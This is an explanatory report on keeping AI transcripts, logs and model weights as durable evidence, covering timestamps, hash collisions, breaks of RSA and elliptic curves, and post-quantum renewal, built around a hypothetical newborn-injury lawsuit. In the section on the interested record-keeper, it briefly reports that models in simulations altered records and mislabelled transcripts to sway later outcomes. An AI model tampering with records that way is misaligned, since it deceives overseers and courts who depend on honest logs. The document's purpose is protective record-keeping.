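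Preserving weights is also different from keeping a model available. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic made an exception and kept it available. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has made no such commitment for later models, because the cost of running models grows roughly in proportion to their number. Occasional access would be enough for retrospective analysis, provided that the developer also keeps the software needed to run the weights, which is a familiar problem for archivists.

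If Anthropic closed, the guaranteed period would end. The weights would probably be among the company's most valuable assets, and a buyer could keep them, delete them or refuse access to them. The AI Act's rule for bankrupt providers wouldn't help, since it covers documentation, not weights. Escrow partly solves this problem for business software. A supplier leaves its source code with a third party, which releases it to customers if the supplier fails. A developer could do the same with encrypted weights, but the agreement would have to specify who may use them afterwards and set aside money to store them.

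Models with openly published weights are less likely to be lost, because many people hold copies. The manufacturer in the newborn example could have chosen such a model for this reason. It would still need to record exactly which version it used, including any changes it made.

### The interested record-keeper

An interested record-keeper is someone who writes or holds a record and has something to lose from what it contains. In retrospective analysis, this can be the AI system as well as the company. In simulations, Anthropic has found models altering records and mislabelling transcripts to influence what happens later. These findings and the faked transcripts in the Hugging Face attack are both reasons to keep records where the model can't reach them.

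Companies have reasons to prefer a mild account, because they worry about lawsuits, regulators and their reputation. They also choose what to search, which cases to publish and how much detail to give. In its October review, Anthropic left out the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Both reasons are fair, but the omission leaves outsiders with little to check. To its credit, Anthropic revised its account of the break-ins against its own interest and published the full Mythos 5 transcript, but a rule on custody of records also has to work for companies that would behave worse.

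Outsiders could check the police tip because the website had kept its own copy. They could also check the UK AI Security Institute's tests. The institute had run them itself, so it could disclose what Mythos 5 did without waiting for the developer, and it published an independent report alongside Anthropic's later assessment. In both cases, someone outside Anthropic had a record before the company explained what had happened.

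For most sessions, no such second record exists. A developer could create one by regularly sending encrypted copies to an outside custodian, under an agreement that lets an auditor or a court open them and bars the developer from deleting them early. An outside timestamp alone would expose later changes but would not stop the developer from destroying an embarrassing transcript. The custodian would also have to check for gaps, for instance by comparing the number of sessions it receives with bills from the developer's computing provider.

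Like timestamps, the deliveries have to start before anyone suspects a problem. Anthropic used Claude to review the transcripts in its widest search, but a model may share the blind spots of the older model it is checking, or inherit its faults. A second review by another developer's model, using the custodian's copy, would be a much better check.

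## Why digital proof weakens with age

A timestamp that the newborn's hospital obtains in March 2031 is good evidence in 2032 but may prove nothing by 2045, even if every byte of the log and the timestamp has survived. Its power to convince a stranger depends on secret keys staying secret, outside companies doing their jobs, and nobody solving certain mathematical problems, and the hospital has very little control over these.

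### Keys, certificates and the companies behind them

Anyone who checks the hospital's signature needs a reason to believe that the public key belongs to the hospital. A certificate provides this reason. It is a statement, signed by a company called a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a particular organisation until a given date.

Suppose the hospital's certificate runs from January 2030 to January 2033, and someone steals the secret key in June 2032. The thief can sign the altered log, whose root is 12, with any date, and the signature will pass. The certificate authority can revoke the certificate to warn people not to trust the key, but that doesn't show which signatures are the hospital's and which are the thief's. An outside timestamp can show that a signature was made before the theft. The genuine log has one from March 2031, fifteen months before the theft, so a reader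 can still accept it. Without a timestamp, a signature could have come from either the hospital or the thief.

Certificate authorities have lost control of their keys too. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google that somebody used to spy on people in Iran. The intruder had also reached the servers that held DigiNotar's logs, so investigators couldn't rely on the logs to count the false certificates. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, its customers had to replace their certificates, and the company went bankrupt within weeks.

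An expired certificate is a much milder problem, because expiry doesn't suggest forgery. But a reader in 2038 still has to establish that the hospital signed before January 2033 and that the authority had not revoked the certificate by then. The timestamp establishes the date. Revocation is harder to check, because authorities normally remove a revoked certificate from their published lists soon after it expires. If nobody saved the list from March 2031, the reader can't rule out that the key had already been stolen when somebody signed the log.

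A timestamp is a signature, so the timestamp authority's key and certificate can fail in the same ways. If the authority closes, anyone with its public key can still check its old timestamps, but nobody is left to answer questions about its clock or to announce that its key has leaked.

The authority could also lie about the date. In 2016 Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, found that the certificate authority WoSign had backdated certificates to get around a ban on an outdated hash function. A hospital can protect itself fairly cheaply by getting timestamps from two unrelated authorities.

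### Matching a hash and finding a collision

That outdated hash function was SHA-1. People often call SHA-1 and its predecessor MD5 "broken", but it is far harder for an attacker to find an input that matches a given hash than to find two inputs that share a hash.

An attacker trying to match an existing hash must find a new file that produces it. A collision is any two files that share a hash, and the attacker can choose both. With the toy log's two-digit hashes, matching the root 77 takes about 100 tries on average. Finding a collision takes only about 13, because each new file can match any earlier one. The same effect makes it more likely than not that two people in a group of 23 share a birthday.

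For a hash of *n* bits, matching takes about 2ⁿ tries and a collision about 2ⁿᐟ². Weaknesses in the design can reduce this further.

| Hash function | Tries to match an existing hash | Tries to find a collision | What researchers have achieved in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 (128 bits) | 2¹²⁸ | 2⁶⁴ | Collisions within seconds on an ordinary computer |
| SHA-1 (160 bits) | 2¹⁶⁰ | 2⁸⁰ | A collision in 2017, after about 2⁶³ calculations |
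| SHA-256 (256 bits) | 2²⁵⁶ | 2¹²⁸ | No collision |

Nobody has publicly shown a practical way to create data that matches an existing hash, even for MD5. An outsider therefore can't alter the newborn's log in 2038 and still match the old root.

The log's own operator is in a stronger position, because it can prepare two versions before it asks for a timestamp. Suppose the manufacturer runs the log, still uses SHA-1, and on 1 March 2031 creates two files with the same hash. One file records that the doctor's screen showed a warning about low birth weight, and the other records that it didn't. The manufacturer sends the hash to the timestamp authority, whose statement fits both files. In 2038 the manufacturer can produce whichever file helps it. If the log uses a Merkle tree, a single collision anywhere in the tree is enough to allow this kind of substitution.

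In 2008, researchers carried out this kind of trick with two certificates that had the same MD5 hash. One was harmless, and the other let them issue certificates for any website. A commercial authority signed the harmless one, and the signature was also valid for the other. Leurent and Peyrin estimated in 2020 that creating a SHA-1 collision between two files with different, freely chosen beginnings would cost about $45,000.

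A dishonest operator would have to prepare the second version before it knew about any harm, so that version would need to contain something generic that might be useful in any lawsuit, such as a warning or a version number. The colliding files also need some random-looking bytes, which are easy to hide in an image but harder in a short line of text. Despite these limits, there is no good reason to take the risk, because SHA-256 is free.

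A hash can still be useful evidence after its hash function has been broken. If a newspaper printed a file's MD5 hash in 1998, a file that matches it today is almost certainly the original. Nobody is known to have been able to produce MD5 collisions (two different files with the same hash) at that time, and creating a new file to match an old hash is still impractical. The same hash would be weak evidence if it came from a database that somebody could have edited last year.

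### Forging a signature years later

Signatures can fail more completely than hashes. Most signatures today use RSA or elliptic curves. In both, the secret key can be calculated from the public key, and the signature is safe only because the calculation would take too long.

In RSA, the public key includes a large number made by multiplying two primes. Suppose the hospital picks 5 and 17, so its public number is 85. To check a signature, a reader cubes it, divides by 85 and confirms that the remainder equals the root of the log. If the root is 77, the hospital's signature is 83, because 83³ is 571,787, which leaves a remainder of 77.

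To find 83, the hospital needed a secret exponent. It calculated (5 − 1) × (17 − 1) = 64, then looked for a number that gives a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 64. That number is 43, since 3 × 43 = 129. Raising 77 to the power of 43 and dividing by 85 leaves a remainder of 83.

Anyone who can split 85 into 5 and 17 can find the private number, 43, in the same way. A forger can then use it to sign 12, the root of the altered log, which gives the signature 23. The forged signature passes the same check as the real one, because 23³ is 12,167, which leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 85. Nothing in the signature shows when it was made. Signatures used in practice involve some extra steps, and the public number usually has more than 600 digits. Nobody has publicly split one that long.

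Cryptographers have known for many years that a large enough quantum computer could efficiently solve the problems behind both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography (Koblitz and Menezes, 2015). Nobody has built one yet. The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) includes the failure of authentication among the consequences of such a machine, alongside the better-known threat to encrypted data.

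The forger doesn't have to steal anything or have been near the hospital in 2031, because the public key is in every copy of the certificate and the hospital can't take it back. In 2040 the forger could also work out the timestamp authority's secret key and produce a statement that root 12 existed at 14:05 on 1 March 2031. A court would then have two logs, each with a valid signature and a valid timestamp.

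A break also helps people disown genuine records. A manufacturer whose real signature is on a damaging log could argue in 2043 that anyone might have forged it, and the signature alone could no longer prove otherwise. The family would need proof that doesn't depend on the broken scheme, such as a copy of the root 77 that their lawyer printed and filed with a notary years earlier.

### Why secrecy and integrity have different deadlines

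Encryption often depends on the same mathematics as signatures, but the consequences of a break are different. Suppose the hospital sends encrypted transcripts to an outside custodian in 2031, using RSA to protect the encryption key, and an eavesdropper copies the traffic. If someone breaks RSA in 2040, the eavesdropper can read everything. The hospital could have re-encrypted its own files in 2035, but this would have done nothing to the eavesdropper's copy. Secrecy therefore lasts long enough only if:

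date of encryption + years the data must stay secret < date of the break

Medical data about a newborn might have to stay secret for eighty years. RSA would have to survive until 2111.

Integrity doesn't require the original signature to survive that long. In 2038 the hospital can put a new timestamp over the log, the old signature and the old timestamp, using a post-quantum signature, which relies on different mathematics from RSA and elliptic curves. When RSA breaks in 2040, a forger can produce a false RSA signature with a date in 2031, but not a post-quantum timestamp from 2038. A court in 2043 can still trust the log. The condition is:

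date of renewal < date of the break

The new timestamp will also have a break date, so the hospital has to repeat this before then. If the hospital first renews in 2041, the new timestamp proves only that the log existed in 2041, by which time someone could have forged it.

This is mostly good news for record keepers. Nobody can restore the secrecy of data that an eavesdropper has already copied, but a signed record from 2026 or 2031 stays as provable as it ever was if someone renews it before the signature method is broken. However, the method is broken as soon as one person can break it, and that person may not tell anyone, so record keepers may not know when it is too late to renew.

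### The warnings of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in ..." (text in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The NSA and two other US agencies added that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (reported in Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

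In OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* the same day, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's call and urged organisations to adopt the post-quantum standards of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that standardises cryptography.

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so a software patch can't remove them. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. But both are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, and their critical systems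 will finish earlier.

British officials also see no immediate threat. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The NCSC still wants organisations to move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, the date in its existing timetable, and Whitehouse stressed that the deadlines "aren't optional".

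These assurances are reasonable for online banking, where a signature usually has to hold for a few seconds. They are less useful for a log that somebody may need to verify in 2043, because an attack that only a national intelligence agency can afford today may be cheap by then.

### What outsiders infer about RSA and elliptic curves

Neither the governments nor the companies have said which algorithms are affected, how much an attack would cost or whether it would need a quantum computer. Outside experts have tried to infer the answers from the wording of the NSA's advice.

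In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. These include P-256 and Curve25519, which protect much of the internet. He thinks RSA and the larger curve P-384 might be good enough for a while, because the NSA still allows them as a stopgap. He also thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers, since nobody has mentioned a big advance in quantum machines.

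The mathematics makes this plausible. *A riddle wrapped in a curve*, by the cryptographer Matthew Green in Cryptography Engineering, explains that a 256-bit curve gives about as much security as a 3,072-bit RSA key, but only as long as nobody finds a better attack on curves. The best public attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps on P-256 and 2¹⁹² on P-384. If a new method halved both exponents, P-256 would take 2⁶⁴ steps, which a well-funded attacker could manage, while P-384 would take 2⁹⁶, about four billion times as many.

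Others are less sure. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, points out that the NSA's earlier guidance specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so they would be on its list with or without a new attack. The security developer Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, notes that the NSA usually recommends one algorithm from each broad family, so an algorithm it leaves out isn't necessarily insecure.

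Reports conflict on whether the discovery affects RSA. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had been briefed, told organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. But *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) cites the Financial Times for the claim that RSA is not affected. Prince may have just been cautious, since a quantum computer would break both RSA and elliptic curves anyway.

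Wang also suspects that the NSA has known about the weakness for more than a decade. The agency left P-256 off its list in 2015, and its advice not to spend much on switching to its recommended elliptic-curve algorithms already puzzled Koblitz and Menezes that year. This is speculation, and there are more innocent explanations. But if Wang is right, at least one organisation had found the break before 2015, and nobody else could have known that the time for renewal had passed.

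Valsorda and Hurst both wrote before the statement of 5 December. The statement confirmed a real mathematical weakness in current algorithms, which makes Valsorda's reading more likely but doesn't prove it. A record-keeper should probably first renew proof that relies only on a 256-bit elliptic curve, then proof that relies on RSA. Many timestamp authorities sign with RSA, so if the problem affects only elliptic curves, most existing timestamps are still sound.

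SLH-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum signature standards, also provides indirect evidence about hashes. It depends entirely on hash functions, and some versions use SHA-256. If the weaknesses don't affect SLH-DSA, presumably nobody has found a way to create different data that matches an existing SHA-256 hash. This is weaker evidence that nobody can create collisions, which are pairs of different inputs with the same hash, because the standard's basic design can tolerate them.

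### When NIST plans to retire older algorithms

NIST announced in 2022 that people should stop using SHA-1 by the end of 2030. In a November 2024 draft, it proposed dates for deprecating and then disallowing RSA and elliptic-curve algorithms. Organisations may still use a deprecated algorithm if they accept some risk, but they must stop using it once it is disallowed.

| Algorithm | NIST's date |
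|---|---|
| SHA-1 | Stop using by 31 December 2030 |
| RSA with 2,048-bit keys | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 (draft) |
| RSA with keys of 3,072 bits or more | Disallowed after 2035 (draft) |
| P-256, P-384 and Ed25519 signatures | Disallowed after 2035 (draft) |

Otto reports that a 2026 executive order moved the US government's deadline for completing the change in its own systems from 2035 to 2030. New equipment for national security systems must resist quantum computers from 1 January 2027.

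These dates set when organisations should stop making new signatures, but they are poor guides to when old ones become forgeable. NIST tries to retire algorithms before anyone can break them, and its rules have generally let agencies keep checking some old signatures after they must stop making new ones. A mathematical discovery could also break an algorithm years before its scheduled retirement. If the draft's dates applied to the newborn's hospital, the hospital could still sign the log with P-256 in March 2031, even though Valsorda thinks the curve may be broken by then.

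### How far to trust the newer schemes

Two results from 2026 suggest that if RSA and elliptic curves are being phased out, the hospital shouldn't count on any single replacement to last thirty years.

HAWK was a candidate for a future US standard for post-quantum signatures. It had survived two years of expert review, but nobody had deployed it. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK that its model Claude Mythos Preview had developed in about sixty hours of work with a researcher. Anthropic had told HAWK's designers in June, and announced the attack on NIST's public mailing list the day it was published.

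The attack reduced the work of recovering a key for HAWK-256, the smallest version, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, according to The Hacker News (2026). That makes recovering a key about 67 million times easier. For the two larger versions, the estimates fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸², so attacking them is still impractical. Green wrote in Cryptography Engineering (2026) that doubling the key sizes could in theory repair HAWK, but would reduce the efficiency that was the reason for using it. He added that the attack does not carry over to Falcon, a related scheme that NIST is standardising.

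The security of two NIST standards that people are already adopting depends on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. ML-KEM protects encryption keys, and ML-DSA makes signatures. Both use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes them faster. Anthropic's papers on lattices, published on 30 November, describe a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure.

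The result is asymptotic, meaning it describes how the work grows as the lattice gets larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old attack takes 2¹²⁸ steps at size 256 and 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ at size 8,192, while a new attack takes 2¹²⁸⁰ and 2³³⁸⁰ steps at the same sizes. The new attack would help only with very large lattices. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use building blocks of size 256 and become stronger by adding more blocks of the same size.

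In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of outside cryptographers estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the two standards. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) advises people who already use the standards to do nothing for now. *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the NCSC told organisations to keep to their existing timelines.

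Neither the weaknesses behind the NSA's warning nor the lattice papers break NIST's post-quantum standards, and the two are unrelated, as Anthropic and OpenAI stated on 5 December. But CIRG expects improvements to the lattice attack in the near future, and nobody knows whether they will make the attack practical. Anthropic said it had become somewhat less confident that the mathematics of ML-KEM and ML-DSA will hold up over the long run, which is a concern for a signature that has to last until 2061.

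Newer schemes can also fail because of bad software. On the cr.yp.to blog (2026), the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein counts three rounds of emergency patches to the reference software for ML-KEM. Attackers could learn secrets by measuring how long the software took to run. If a signing key leaks this way, an attacker can forge signatures even if the scheme's mathematics is sound.

CIRG recommends using the highest security level that an application can support and combining schemes based on different mathematics. A log's operator could sign each root twice, once with ML-DSA and once with SLH-DSA. If readers accept the root only when both signatures are valid, a forger would have to break both schemes.

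SLH-DSA is probably the safer choice if the hospital wants only one, because the log already depends on a hash function and SLH-DSA adds no other mathematical assumption. Its main drawbacks are slow signing and large signatures. The smallest is 7,856 bytes, compared with 64 for P-256. These drawbacks matter for a website that handles thousands of connections a second, but a hospital that signed one root every hour would produce only about 69 megabytes of signatures a year.

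## Renewing digital proof before it fails

Cryptographers worked out in the early 1990s how to put new proof over old proof before the old proof fails.

### Timestamps linked in a chain

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) starts from the laboratory notebook. Scientists fill its numbered, sewn-in pages in order, so it is hard to add a backdated entry later. Haber and Stornetta wanted the same protection for digital files, even if a dishonest timestamp service was willing to sign any date.

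In their scheme, the service numbers its certificates and copies details of each one into the next. Suppose the newborn's root, 77, receives certificate 501. A law firm makes the next request, and its certificate, 502, also contains 77. A bakery then gets certificate 503, which contains a hash computed partly from 77. If the manufacturer later bribes the service to issue a false certificate 501 for root 12, a judge can ask the law firm for certificate 502 and see the original root. To hide the change, the service would have to fake a run of later certificates long enough that the judge gives up checking.

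The order of the certificates would survive a break of RSA because it doesn't depend on signatures. But it relies on strangers keeping their certificates, and the bakery may close before 2053.

In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (1992), Bayer, Haber and Stornetta proposed a more durable way to prove a file's date. A time-stamping service would combine many requests into a Merkle tree and print the root in a newspaper, which libraries would keep on microfilm. A customer who kept the few hashes linking their file to the printed root could prove the date without any other records. The company Surety has used Haber and Stornetta's ideas since 1995, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020). The article shows Haber in 2018 with that day's hash circled in the New York Times.

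A timestamp proves only that nobody backdated the file. Haber and Stornetta explain that this is still valuable if a company routinely timestamps all its documents, because by the time it learns which few are incriminating and how it would need to change them, it is too late to backdate the altered versions. In the newborn case, the manufacturer has no reason to alter the recorded dose until the parents complain in 2037, and by then an outsider has held the root for six years. Haber and Stornetta also suggested hashing each day's documents into one log and timestamping only the log, much as designs for AI logs do now.

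### Putting a new timestamp over an old one

Haber and Stornetta saw that if a hash function fails, every timestamp that relied on it comes into question, whereas electronic payments already made with it remain valid. They proposed timestamping each old certificate again, with a newer method, before the old method breaks.

Bayer and colleagues made a small correction a year later, pointing out that the new timestamp must cover the document as well as the old certificate. The old certificate identifies the document only by its hash, so if only the certificate is renewed and someone learns to produce a different file with the same hash, the renewed certificate fits both files.

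If the hospital renews the newborn's proof in this way before anyone breaks RSA, a court can still rely on the original date in 2031, not just the renewal date.

*MoPS*, a design for long-term storage, uses the term "validity period" for the time in which a key, signature or hash is secure. *MoPS* (2017) requires each new layer of proof to arrive before the previous layer's validity period ends. For three layers, the condition is:

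date of layer 2 < end of layer 1's validity  
date of layer 3 < end of layer 2's validity  
date of the check < end of layer 3's validity

If any of these fails, adding a stronger layer later can't repair the chain. The hospital only has to watch the newest layer for signs of weakness as long as all of them hold.

The reader also needs to know that each authority's key was valid when it signed the timestamp. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001; RFC 3161) sets out what happens when an authority stops using a key. If the key has not been stolen and the revocation notice gives a reason, such as the authority closing down, timestamps made before the revocation stay valid. If the notice gives no reason, readers should reject every timestamp made with the key. If the key has been stolen, a timestamp made with it is no longer sufficient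 proof by itself, although the authority's audit trail or a timestamp from another authority may help readers tell real timestamps from forged ones.

Adams and colleagues advise timestamping old timestamps again, because every key has a limited lifetime. They recommend this only if authentic copies of the old revocation lists are available, and otherwise suggest using a notary. The hospital should therefore save the revocation list with each timestamp.

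### Renewing the timestamp or rebuilding the tree

*Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007) turned the idea into an internet standard, RFC 4998, for data that people may have to keep for thirty years or more. An "evidence record" holds all the layers of proof for a file, and the hospital can store this record with the file or separately. The standard has two kinds of renewal, and which one is needed depends on what is ageing.

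| | Timestamp renewal | Hash-tree renewal |
|---|---|---|
| When to use it | The newest timestamp's signature or certificate is ageing | The hash function used in the tree is ageing |
| What the new timestamp covers | The old timestamp | The original records and all the old proof, hashed again with a stronger function |
| Does it need the original records? | No | Yes |

The toy log shows why rebuilding the tree requires the original records. Record 2 gives a dose of 6 mg and has the hash 07. A forger changes the dose to 4 mg and adds meaningless characters until the hash is 07 again, which takes about a hundred tries because the hash has only two digits. The root is still 77, so the forged log fits the 2031 timestamp and every later timestamp that covers only the 2031 timestamp, however strong the new signatures are.

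To prevent this, the hospital has to hash the real record 2 with a better function, say one with ten digits, while the two-digit hash is still secure. The forger's version will almost certainly have a different ten-digit hash. The hospital needs the record itself to do this, because nobody can calculate the new hash from the old one, 07.

Nobody is close to producing a second file that matches an existing SHA-256 hash, so the signatures will probably need renewing before the hashes do. Even so, the hospital might as well rebuild the hash tree at every renewal. At 20 gigabytes of transcripts a year, 22 years of records come to 440 gigabytes, which a computer could hash in about 15 minutes at 500 megabytes a second. An AI developer with hundreds of millions of transcripts would need a few days on one machine, and longer if the files were in offline storage.

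The "hash-only" stage in AILEX's draft makes this kind of renewal impossible, because the operator has destroyed the content. If the family had its own copy of the newborn's log, they could check it against the hospital's fingerprint only while SHA-256 remains secure. The draft requires software to support a change of algorithms but describes no procedure for renewing old proof.

Deleting one patient's record causes less trouble because the hospital can keep the record's hash in the tree, so the proofs for the other patients' records still work. At the next hash-tree renewal, the hospital rehashes the remaining records.

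Encrypted records are harder to protect. If the hospital timestamps an encrypted file and later re-encrypts the contents with a stronger cipher, the bytes change and the old proof no longer matches the file. Gondrom and colleagues suggest that a notary could certify the conversion. They also warn that with some ciphers, a dishonest operator might find another key that decrypts the same file to different contents. The hospital can avoid both problems by hashing the unencrypted record, after adding random data so that nobody can guess a short record from its hash.

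Software for all this already exists. Bouncy Castle, a widely used cryptography library, offers both kinds of renewal (*Class ERSEvidenceRecord*). *ELSA* (2018), a research design for large datasets, renews many files at once by combining their old timestamps under a single new one. It also reveals nothing about the data to the company running the renewals, which would suit a hospital that wants to outsource the job.

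### Kao's three ways to protect old AI logs

*Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* (Kao, 2025) applies these ideas to AI logs in medicine and finance. Kao works for Codebat Technologies, a vendor whose logging platform is the paper's case study. The code is not public, and Kao calls the figures "illustrative rather than definitive".

Each AI job on the platform leaves a 320-byte record, made up of eight hashes (of the model, the input, the output and so on) and an elliptic-curve signature. The format comes from a companion paper, *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025). Kao describes three ways to prepare such a log for quantum computers:

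- Put two signatures on every new record, one of the existing kind and one post-quantum.
- Re-sign each old record with a post-quantum key, inside secure hardware.
- Group old records into batches, build a Merkle tree for each batch and sign only the roots.

Signing only the roots takes far fewer signatures. Kao's example is an archive of 100 million records in batches of 4,096. The table uses the paper's size and speed estimates for ML-DSA-65, a middle-strength version of ML-DSA, and for the smallest SLH-DSA signature.

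| | Signing every record | Signing one root per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Number of signatures | 100,000,000 | 24,415 |
| Storage with ML-DSA-65 (3,309 bytes each) | 331 GB | 81 MB |
| Time on one processor core with ML-DSA-65 (5,000 a second) | 5.6 hours | 5 seconds |
| Time on one processor core with SLH-DSA (5 a second) | 231 days | 81 minutes |
| Extra proof for each record | None | 12 hashes, or 384 bytes |

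Each proof has twelve hashes because halving a batch of 4,096 records twelve times leaves one record. The hospital doesn't have to store these proofs, since it can recalculate them from the batch whenever someone asks for one.

Batches make SLH-DSA, the more cautious choice, practical for a very large archive, and they reduce the number of requests to an outside timestamp authority. Storage is a weaker reason to use them, because even 331 gigabytes would cost only about $10 a month at three cents per gigabyte. The hospital could also combine the 24,415 roots into one more tree and timestamp a single root for the whole archive. Each proof would then have 27 hashes, or 864 bytes.

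Kao proves that if a log signs each record and links the records in a hash chain, an attacker with a quantum computer can't forge a record, produce two different logs with the same final hash, or use one record as evidence of two different events. The proofs assume that nobody can find collisions in the hash function or forge the post-quantum signature, and that the signing key never leaks. Kao leaves attacks on the hardware and software to future work.

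One proof counts a second valid signature on the same record as a forgery, so it needs a slightly stronger assumption than the paper states. This hardly matters, because a second signature wouldn't change the record, and the designers of ML-DSA meant the scheme to prevent such signatures anyway. The proof about conflicting logs doesn't cover logs built from Merkle trees, and Kao lists extending it to them as an open problem. This gap is also small, because Merkle trees depend on the same property of the hash function as chains do.

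### What an operator's own signature proves

A much bigger problem with re-signing old records is that the re-signing must be honest and the log must still be unmodified at the time. Kao states this as an assumption, but in a lawsuit the two sides often disagree about it.

Suppose the manufacturer runs the newborn's log and has never sent a root to anyone outside the company. In 2037, after the parents complain, it changes the recorded dose from 6 mg to 4 mg. It still has its old secret key, so it signs the new root, 12, and dates the signature 2031. A month later it re-signs the whole log with ML-DSA in secure hardware. Every signature passes, even though the recorded dose is false.

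The new signature shows at most that this version of the log existed when the manufacturer re-signed it, and only the manufacturer vouches for that date. If an outside authority had timestamped the re-signed log in 2037, a court would know that the log existed in this form by then. To know that nobody had changed it since 2031, the court would also need an outside timestamp from 2031 that was still sound when the 2037 timestamp covered it. An organisation that relies on its own signatures today can't get a timestamp for a past date, so it should have its existing logs timestamped by an outside authority now.

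### Choosing an outside witness

A timestamp authority is the simplest outside witness. The previous section recommended two unrelated authorities in case one lies or loses its key, but a second authority doesn't help if both sign with RSA and somebody breaks it. Gondrom and colleagues therefore recommend keeping at least two separate evidence records, using different hash functions and authorities with different signature algorithms. If one algorithm turns out to have been weak all along, the other record still provides proof.

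This differs from putting two signatures on one record, as in Kao's first method. If a reader accepts either signature, forgery is easier than with a single signature, because the forger can attack the weaker scheme.

A transparency log is a public Merkle tree whose operator should add entries but never change or remove them. Anyone who remembers an old root can check this. Suppose the newborn's log, with root 77, were public and the hospital added four more records with a combined hash of 15. By the toy rule, the new root is 46, because 3 × 77 + 15 = 246. A reader who remembers 77 needs only 15 to confirm that the new log contains the old one. If the hospital had replaced 77 with 12, the new root would be 51 instead of 46.

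Such checks don't protect people who never compare what they saw, although *Right to History* presents the checks as a guarantee that nobody has forked the log. The operator could show root 46 to the family's expert and root 51 to the court, then extend both versions consistently for years.

Witnesses make it much harder to get two conflicting roots accepted. They are independent organisations that remember the log's last root and sign a new one only if it extends the old. If readers require signatures from three of five witnesses, two conflicting roots would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both. If readers require four of five, at least three witnesses would have to sign both, but the log stalls whenever two are offline.

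In 1991, Haber and Stornetta proposed using a file's hash to select which customers of a timestamping service had to sign it, so that a forger couldn't choose accomplices. If half the customers were dishonest, a forger would need about a million tries to find a file whose twenty signers were all dishonest. A computer could do that easily, but sixty signers would require about 10¹⁸ tries.

Proofs from transparency logs still need renewal, because witnesses' signatures age too. The logs can also disappear, so the hospital has to keep its own copy of the proof and the witnesses' signatures. Operators retire logs of website certificates, for example, once the certificates have expired.

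Hashes printed in a newspaper don't depend on signatures. To replace 77 with 12, a forger would have to alter copies of the newspaper in many libraries. *Enabling the Long-Term Archival of Signed Documents through Time Stamping* describes a similar arrangement that lets a reader check a timestamp after the timestamping service no longer exists, as long as an archive of its published history survives. But a newspaper dates a hash only to the day, and the hospital still has to keep the hashes that connect its log to the printed root.

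A public blockchain works somewhat like a newspaper that appears every few seconds. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, the first root an operator publishes for each batch counts, and if the operator later publishes a different one, that is evidence of misconduct. Readers must know which account belongs to the operator. The design also assumes that the chain stays available and unaltered, which is a lot to assume about any particular blockchain in 2053.

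| Outside witness | What readers rely on | What happens if someone breaks RSA and elliptic curves |
|---|---|---|
| One timestamp authority using RSA | Its key, clock and honesty | The proof fails unless the hospital has already renewed it |
| Two authorities with unrelated signature schemes | At least one of them staying sound | The post-quantum timestamp survives |
| Transparency log with witnesses | Enough honest witnesses | The proof survives if enough witnesses used post-quantum signatures |
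| Printed hash | Copies in many libraries, and the hash function | The proof survives |
| Public blockchain | The chain staying available and unaltered | It depends on the chain's design and on old copies |

For the newborn's log, timestamps from two authorities that use unrelated cryptographic schemes, plus a root printed once a year, would be a sensible combination. The authorities give a precise time, and the printed root is a fallback if the hospital misses a renewal. All three can cover the same root, so this requires little more than a single timestamp would.

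### Renewal in the newborn case

The last product claim, for an injury that was slow to emerge, expires on 1 September 2053. If the hospital timestamps the log in March 2031 and renews the proof every five years, it has to renew in 2036, 2041, 2046 and 2051. If it has a 2% chance of missing each renewal, and any miss breaks the chain, the chance of a break is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%. If the child sues on the last day and the case takes five years, the hospital needs a fifth renewal in 2056, and the risk rises to almost 10%.

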